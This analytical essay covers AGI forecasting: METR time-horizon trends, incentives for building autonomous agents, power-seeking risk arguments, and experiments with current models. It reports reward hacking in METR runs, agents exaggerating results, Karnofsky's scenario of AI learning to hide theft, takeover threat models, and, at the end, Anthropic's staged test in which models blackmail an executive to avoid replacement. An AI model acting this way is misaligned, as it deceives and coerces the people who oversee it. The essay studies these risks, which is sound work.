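Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, and METR chooses *α* and *β* to match the agent's results as closely as possible. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so the formula means that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds by the same factor. If each doubling halves the odds, an agent with even odds on four-hour tasks has odds of 2 to 1 on two-hour tasks and 4 to 1 (an 80% success rate) on one-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is therefore four hours, and its 80% time horizon is one hour.

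METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though it is often misread as the time the agent spends working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent succeeds about half the time on tasks at its horizon, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so two hours means what a new hire could do in that time, and a regular employee would often be quicker.

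When METR plotted these horizons against the models' release dates, the points lay close to an exponential curve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year at the slowest of these rates and about 17-fold at the fastest.

Extending the trend takes one line of arithmetic. After *m* months, with a doubling time of *d* months, a horizon *H*₀ becomes

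*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*)

In late November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was about five hours. Thirteen months later, at the end of 2026, the best horizon should be 5 × 2^(13/7) ≈ 18 hours if it doubles every 7 months, and 5 × 2^(13/3.6) ≈ 61 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. After another thirteen months, it would be about 66 or 750 hours. The forecast depends mostly on which past period the forecaster considers the better guide.

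### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, faced this choice in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She thought growth might have sped up recently, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra (2026) had written in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative, and she guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

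The 12-hour estimate alone would not have justified such a large change, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that range is almost exactly the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the new model might not have improved at all. METR had few long tasks to help narrow the range, and it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more. Cotra's other reasons were that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least once, and that agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

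In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its time-horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so for half a year nobody could properly check extrapolations of the trend. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

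Astra came out in early September, a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. A horizon of five hours would have grown to about 13 hours by then if it doubled every seven months, and to about 30 if it doubled every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours. The comparison is imperfect because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, but the faster trend was clearly the better guide, and the horizon had already passed Cotra's original December median by September. If growth continued at the same rate, the horizon would be a little under 90 hours at the end of the year, so her revised guess may be slightly high.

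Cotra also doubts that the measure will make sense for much longer. Splitting a one-hour debugging job among several people rarely helps, because whoever fixes the failing test has to keep the whole problem in mind, but a manager can usually divide a year-long project into smaller pieces. She compares such projects to an arithmetic test with 100 questions, which is a set of 100 tasks that take 30 seconds each. If all long projects were like that, agents that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could work through a project of any size, and their horizon would in effect be unlimited. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

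### How far to trust the numbers

The growth rate of METR's time horizons has held up better than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in its figures for how long tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

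If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend itself. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

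The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mostly because the new tasks lowered its estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, examined how much improvement each doubling of a model's horizon represents. METR's formula assumes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big an advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both multiply the length by ten. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship between length and difficulty from the data, and found that tasks got hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore cross that range with a small improvement. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so part of the rapid growth after GPT-4 required less improvement than it seemed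 to. This doesn't explain the growth from five hours to a week, because above 30 minutes difficulty rose with length much as METR had assumed. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus objected that calling an early success in AI a first step towards full machine intelligence assumes that the remaining steps exist and lead there. This objection would apply even if every measurement in a trend were correct. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credited it to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had noticed in the 1960s that AI researchers treated early successes this way. Dreyfus compared this to climbing a hill and concluding that one will reach the sky by carrying on.

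Many kinds of growth follow an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The left half of that curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so METR's data can't rule out that its trend will level off too. METR says it doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowing yet, and without any slowing in the data, small errors lead to wildly different estimates of where the curve will level off.

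Dreyfus was right about the 1960s, when researchers had programs that worked on toy problems but no measured trend to extend. Today's forecasters have years of measurements, and since January 2026 new models have fit the faster version of the trend, which METR published before those models existed. This is good evidence that the trend will hold for another doubling or two, but weaker evidence that it will hold for five or ten.

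Another part of his objection would stand however long the trend continued. An agent with a horizon of 10,000 hours on METR's tasks would be an exceptional programmer, but AGI means matching people across most cognitive tasks, and progress in software may not carry over to the rest. METR itself expects horizons for different kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It did find similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels, which suggests that growth rates carry over better than horizons do.

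### Work that a program can't mark

A program can score the 228 tasks in METR's January suite. Developers also need automatic scoring for reinforcement learning, which can involve millions of attempts. The tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are therefore also the easiest to train models on, so a trend measured on them will probably rise faster than AI's ability in general.

Several findings support this suspicion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had recently accelerated on three measures of capability, but noted that these measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It warned that progress on other kinds of work might not have accelerated in the same way. METR found in its original research that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, it found that their performance dropped substantially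 when their results were judged as a whole and not only by automatic tests.

METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to score. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. According to Faisal, no model met METR's standard on work that depends heavily on judgment. Sayash Kapoor, who considers extinction forecasts too unreliable for policy, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

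Epoch AI ran a more everyday test, using tasks from its own office, on six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. That standard is demanding, since a model can be useful without being good enough to hire. But the usual definition of AGI implies a similar standard, so the result is more relevant here than another high score in programming.

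### Naam's comparison with work inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how agents perform in their own staff's daily work. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, compared the figures with what people would expect from benchmarks. He used Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and converted models' scores on it into METR-style time horizons.

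In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that the benchmark-based estimates of the horizon at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, for matching models. For figures from the AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were above 100. For the best models available on September 1, his conversion gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

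Twelve minutes seems hard to reconcile with the rest of what OpenAI reported. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) says that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If the two groups are treated as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting METR's kind of curve to these four percentages gives the following very rough horizons.

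| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The estimated task length at which agents become reliable (the 80% horizon) is close to Naam's 12 minutes and barely changes, which agrees with his finding of slow growth. But the 50% horizon, estimated from the same data, more than doubles in seven months because agents got much better at long tasks. OpenAI's agents were still failing at many short tasks in October.

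Naam added replies to three criticisms of his essay. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the ideal measure. He compared the companies' figures with horizons he had inferred from the index, not horizons METR had measured directly, so an error in the conversion would carry over into his ratios. Only a very large error could account for a factor of 33.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because Anthropic has not published comparable figures. Such a lead could help explain the ratio of 133, which compares the best models anywhere with OpenAI's internal work, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, for which he matched the models.

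The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody could do, but researchers at work sometimes ask an agent for things that are impossible or that require information it doesn't have. Suppose that 15% of requests are like this. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. In the earlier example, where doubling a task's length halves the odds, the 80% horizon would shrink from one hour to 15 minutes even though the agent was just as capable. If 20% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at every possible one to reach 80%, so no agent could have a meaningful 80% horizon.

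METR and OpenAI also count success differently. METR leaves the agent alone until it finishes. OpenAI's figures cover only tasks completed without human intervention, so a task presumably doesn't count if a researcher steps in to speed it up, even if the agent would have finished it alone.

So Naam's title is too strong. METR's chart measures performance on tidy, well-specified tasks, and METR had already warned that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job. Many readers have ignored the warning. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Naam's figures are the better starting point for forecasting when companies can leave ordinary work to agents unsupervised, and they imply a considerably later date.

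### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI systems did much of the work of improving AI, past growth rates would underestimate future growth. METR investigated whether this was happening at Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with staff, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the speedup.

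The public evidence for the estimate is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The data for released models alone could be read as a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, argues that this reading doesn't fit the data once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

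Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam thinks a company that expects to double its pace of progress should tell the public more, and he called the redactions irresponsible.

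In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting from AI. She had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version. In her simple model, half of progress used to come from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also need computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the amount of experimenting stays fixed, tripling the rate of improvement takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra settled on roughly ten times, with a great deal of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated about twelve.

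She then pointed out that if the acceleration reinforces itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her word "naive" is fair. The forecast extends a change in the growth rate that researchers have observed once, at one company, and METR could only estimate the size of that change as between 1.3 and 3. The forecast also has the first-step problem, since a high score on an index of existing benchmarks is not the same as superintelligence.

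Google DeepMind's experience seems to suggest the opposite. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google attributed that to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

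The two companies may really differ in how good their models are at research or in how much they use them. But the findings are also closer than they look, because Anthropic and Google used different indexes, and a speed-up of 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, could easily go unnoticed in a year of noisy scores. Writing more code also doesn't speed up research by the same amount. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but forecasts that overall progress will lag behind those measures because AI research has many other bottlenecks. The published evidence indicates that AI is speeding up AI research at some leading companies, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

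### Capability without behaviour

Even if the measurements were exact and the trends continued, a forecaster could use them to predict when an agent could complete a month-long software project half the time, but not whether it would admit its mistakes, ask before deleting a customer's files, or stop when told to. METR's chart records success at assigned tasks, and a loyal agent and a treacherous one could both do those well.

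Capability does limit behaviour. An agent that loses track of its task after an hour can't carry out a plan that would take a person a month, whatever the agent's goals. A takeover or a large fraud would also be messy, with no automatic marking and with people getting in the way, so forecasts based on horizons for tidy software tasks probably predict them too early. Forecasters can therefore use lengthening horizons to estimate when certain kinds of misbehaviour will become possible, but not whether an agent will attempt them.

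METR removes some evidence about behaviour from its results. It searches for runs in which an agent used reward hacking, and its reviewers correct the scores, because they reasonably want to know whether the agent could have done the work without cheating. An agent that cheats on a tenth of its tasks can therefore end up at the same point on the chart as one that never cheats.

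## Predicting what will be built from economic incentives

Some forecasters try to predict what kind of system AGI will be by asking what customers will pay for, because measured trends can't show this. Autonomy, planning and generality (the ability to do many kinds of work) make an AI system more profitable, and companies compete to build whatever is profitable. Future systems will therefore probably have these traits, even though nobody knows how they will be designed.

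However, demand for a product doesn't guarantee that companies can build it. For about twenty years, phone buyers have wanted a battery that lasts a week, but most still charge their phones every night. A forecaster needs other evidence, such as trends in capability, to judge whether companies will succeed in building what they could sell.

### Tools and agents

Around 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that AGI would by default be a tool, like Google Maps. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the user does the driving. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the answer. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so Karnofsky thought people could have most of the benefits of AGI with much less of the danger.

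The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that this arrangement would not last. One reason is delay. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine of which an AI system could do and one of which a person spends checking. If the AI does its part nine times as fast as before, the job takes two hours, and half of that is checking. If the AI needs no time at all, the job still takes an hour. When *h* is the person's share of the original time,

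greatest possible speed-up = 1 / *h*

which is ten in this example. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The faster the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the person, and it may do so even if the AI is worse at some parts of the job.

Branwen's best illustration is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as a misplaced click, were increasingly deciding the games. Chess is a favourable case for this argument, because the program has all the relevant information and no one is legally liable for a lost game. A doctor or lawyer who checks an AI's work may have information about the patient or client that the AI lacks, and can be held responsible for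 mistakes.

Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to read or which experiment to run learns more than one that has to take the data it gets. He offered a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, since an agent can always choose to act as a tool and only answer questions. This is true of the best possible agent, but the agent a company actually buys may act when it shouldn't. Developers have also given language models most of their knowledge by training them to predict fixed text, without letting them choose what to read.

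The economic argument has held up better. GPT-3 could only produce text, which made it close to the pure tool Karnofsky favored, but developers soon connected it and its successors to browsers and command lines. Branwen accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but wrote that "the pressure will always be there".

### Carlsmith's six premises

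In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) made incentives one step in a longer argument. He considered AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or hacking; they make plans and carry them out; and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plans very well but, like Stockfish, lacks the last property. Systems with all three are called "strategic planners" here.

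Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect companies to build AI systems that plan strategically. Planning is useful for much of the work people want done, such as running a business. It may also be cheaper to train one general planner and adapt it to many jobs than to automate each job separately. Finally, planning may emerge in a sophisticated system whether or not its developers want it. He counts all three as incentives. In his sense, there are incentives to make flammable tables if people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, even though no customer wants a fire. So a critic who shows that customers don't want strategic planners has answered only the first reason.

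Carlsmith also had doubts, because claims that a machine would need some human ability to do a task have often been wrong. Self-driving cars, for example, operate with very little understanding of what is going on around them. He also imagined a company automating its chief executive's planning with four separate systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together they pursue the company's earnings, though none does so alone. He put the probability of strong incentives at 80%.

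The table gives his original estimates. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them together gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build strategic planners at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
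| Planners that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them do seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

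Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the six premises.

Incentives directly support only the second premise. They lend some support to the first, because expected profits attract research funding, and to the fourth, because a company under pressure may release a system it has doubts about. They are also relevant to whether a dangerous system would look attractive, which is part of the third premise. But whether training tends to produce power-seeking is a technical question, and whether people could contain it is largely technical too.

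Carlsmith's estimate depends little on the second premise, which concerns incentives. If we were certain of that premise, the estimate would rise from 5.1% to only 6.4%. If we were certain of the first as well, perhaps because of the agents already on sale, it would be about 10%. Two people who agree completely about what companies will build can therefore still disagree greatly about the danger.

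### Racing ahead

Ajeya Cotra began a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, by assuming that companies would race to train the most powerful and general systems they could. She also assumed that they would use methods much like those of the time, rewarding a model for good results on many different tasks, and would do only as much safety work as their everyday commercial problems required. Karnofsky makes a similar assumption in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on Cold Takes. He uses what he calls "nearcasting", asking what would happen if extremely powerful AI arrived in a world otherwise like today's. By then he was describing AI systems that were more than tools. In his scenario, companies tell them to design a car that outsells all the others, or to find a way to make money in the markets.

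Both essays assume that companies will behave like this and describe what would follow, so neither is evidence that they will. Karnofsky wrote that the details of his story were very unlikely to match the future. Incentives are the main reason to take the assumption seriously, but a critic may ask why anyone would race towards a disaster that would also kill them.

Katja Grace answered this in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). One of her examples is a person who can either release the largest model yet or try to call the project off. She thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that destroys humanity. Suppose she values humanity's future ten times as much as her own career, and that calling off the project would end that career. The risk then costs her

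1% × 10 = 0.1 careers

while stopping costs her a whole one, so she goes ahead. Everyone else on Earth bears the same risk without getting the career. Her reason to stop is weaker still if she believes that a competitor will release a similar model anyway. In another example, a client can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. He believes that AI systems like this one are gradually taking power from people, but his own case makes almost no difference to that.

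Grace shows that caring about extinction is not always enough to make people stop. They could still stop, because governments can change the incentives and companies sometimes slow down voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026.

### Many services in place of one agent

Carlsmith's company with its four systems resembles the future that Drexler (2019) recommended and largely expected in *Reframing Superintelligence*. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people value AI for services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every ability. AI systems that automate research could create new services on request, and separate systems could check their work. Together, all these systems could do everything an AGI could do, so he saw no compelling practical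 reason to build an AGI agent, by which he meant a system that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals.

Drexler also thought that competition would make the parts of such a system safer. A company that optimizes a component for one bounded task wants it to spend no resources on anything else, so the component would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument is a good reply to the idea that better performance always means fewer limits on behaviour. It works less well when the task is open-ended, such as making as much money as possible, since almost anything might help with that. Drexler agreed that people might build agents of this kind and that they would pose particularly difficult problems. He also thought that AGI would probably be built unless somebody prevented it, because so many people dream of building it.

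The market has not developed as Drexler's report suggested. Companies now sell one general model that writes code, drafts letters and plans holidays, because once they have paid to train it, using it for another job costs little. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler's later restatement, extends his framework to language models and describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. That makes his view harder to refute but less useful for prediction, because nearly any market would fit it if one model with a thousand uses counts as a thousand services.

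Generality also makes it harder for buyers to know what they are getting. A hospital that buys a program for reading X-rays can test it on old X-rays. If it buys a general agent for the same job, it will probably run the same test, which won't show how the agent behaves when it has access to email.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to deal with such problems much as they have with other inventions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they do not mean minor, and they wrote in a later guide on their site, also called AI as Normal Technology, that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title. They make one argument about the pace of change and another about who stays in control.

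"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products through society. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, retrained workers and managed them differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

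One of their examples is a program from the medical software company Epic that was supposed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having already detected the illness. The example supports their prediction of caution, but also shows that a product can pass its developer's tests despite a serious fault.

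They partly agree with Branwen about control. They accept that a person who has to approve every action will either start approving them without checking or lose out to a less careful competitor. They expect companies to use other methods, such as audits, limited permissions, and automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. More and more human jobs would involve specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Market forces would drive most of this, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense", and regulation would add to the pressure.

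Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of the market rewarding safety is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. But they say social media companies neglected safety for years and prospered, partly because it is very hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. They expect some uses of AI to be like self-driving cars and others to be like social media. They also say that markets fail without regulation because consumers often can't judge safety.

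Regulators also need evidence of harm before they can act. They could revoke Cruise's licence because when a car hits someone, the victim, time and place can be identified. Insurers likewise need a record of claims before they can charge more for a dangerous product. An AI agent that exaggerates its results to please a manager may leave no such evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignores traffic laws, its owners will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. This is a convincing answer to fears about an AI that takes instructions too literally, but less so to fears about one that behaves well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point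 out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. Researchers will have to find out whether those methods work, since that can't be inferred from the profit motive.

Their optimism also depends on AI having limits. They predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. People often give to charity willingly, so this doesn't refute the prediction, but it makes an important part of their case less secure.

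The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both the argument that advanced AI will spread slowly and the argument that control is enough without alignment. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up to the original essay, acknowledges that many readers accept the economic argument but not the one about safety. That position is consistent, because the fact that factories took decades to make good use of electricity doesn't show whether a new machine will do what its owner wants.

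### Faults that buyers can see

A simpler argument for optimism is that customers will switch away from an agent that ignores instructions or steals from its owner, so competition should remove misalignment without anyone planning it.

In Karnofsky's scenario, early customer service systems give false information and insult people, companies train these habits out of them, and observers say that "the market takes care of it". He thinks the observers are wrong, because training can correct only the faults that somebody notices. Suppose a system makes 100 errors a month, customers notice 90 of them, and the company eliminates 81 of those. The 19 errors that remain include all 10 that customers didn't notice.

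| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors customers notice | 90 | 9 |
| Errors nobody notices | 10 | 10 |
| All errors | 100 | 19 |

Customers see a 90% improvement. More than half of the remaining errors go unnoticed, so complaints are now a much worse guide to the system's faults. But the system is much better than it was, partly because of competition.

Karnofsky's argument for catastrophe also requires the claim that training against visible faults teaches a system to hide them. He compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean when his sport cracked down on drugs because he was unusually good at hiding his drug use. In the scenario, AI systems that once stole money whenever they could learn to steal only when nobody would find out. This may happen, but it is a claim about what training does to a model, and economic incentives are not evidence for it. A bank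 will also notice missing money and probably investigate. The problem is most serious where harm appears late or nobody can trace it.

Buyers may also tolerate faults they can see if the harm falls on other people. Grace gives the example of a system that pursues coal mining so aggressively that it greatly benefits the mine's owners in the short term but harms nearly everyone else. Such a system would be doing what its owners want.

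### The market by late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, using whatever accounts the user connects. By December 2 it was offering them to $20-a-month subscribers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) that the company's competing agent, Muse, had reached more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada within a month and a half. Branwen had predicted this kind of product ten years earlier, without knowing how anyone would build it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe in *Aren’t AIs just tools?* that companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

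Forecasts that used economic incentives to predict autonomous AI have therefore done well, though the autonomy has limits. Users decide which accounts a Dot can access, the kind of limited permission that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A product that buys groceries also falls far short of Carlsmith's strategic planners, which have to outperform the best people at work that brings power.

The pace of AI's effects is harder to infer from the market. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. In October 2025, Tech.eu had reported more than 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT, up from 100 million in 2023. This growth is very fast for any product, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned against relying on user counts. A weekly count includes both someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a week and a programmer who uses one all day. In August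 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Software is where agents have spread furthest, and even there the effects shrink on the way to the customer. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Amdahl's law offers a possible explanation. If writing code were about 36% of the work of a release, and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, releases would rise by

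1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) − 1 ≈ 30%

The rest of the time would go on things like deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. This bottleneck gives companies a reason to remove people, but it also delays the benefits until companies have done so. People may resist being removed, or may be worth keeping.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. This suggests that people did not find faults in a larger share of the changes, but it is weaker evidence about the faults they missed, because programmers reverse a change only after noticing something wrong with it, and reviewers had twice as much to read.

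Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct supports the claim that sellers expect buyers to want obedience. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). It requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task if they could complete it only by working around the rules. The draft is evidence against a crude version of the argument from incentives, in which companies always choose more autonomy.

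But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Such a rule is evidence of the motives a company would like its models to have, but customers can't easily check whether the models have them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, seems to accept this. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026), he advised companies to treat an advanced model like any powerful employee who might make mistakes or be compromised, and to make sure an authorised person can always stop it mid-task.

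## Experiments and incidents with present AI systems

Researchers can put an AI model in a situation where it would benefit from misbehaving and record what it does. If it does something that theorists predicted for advanced AI, that supports the prediction. The support is stronger if the cause of the behaviour will still be there in more capable systems. For example, a learner driver who stalls at junctions and one who enjoys speeding may have equally many accidents in their first month. Practice will probably cure the stalling but may make the speeding more dangerous, so an instructor who only counts accidents can't predict how either driver will turn out.

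### Blackmail in a staged company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers invented a company and gave each of 16 models from several developers the job of handling the company's email. In the main version, the instructions told the model to promote American industry. The model could learn from the emails that an executive was about to replace it with a system that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash sent a message threatening to expose him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

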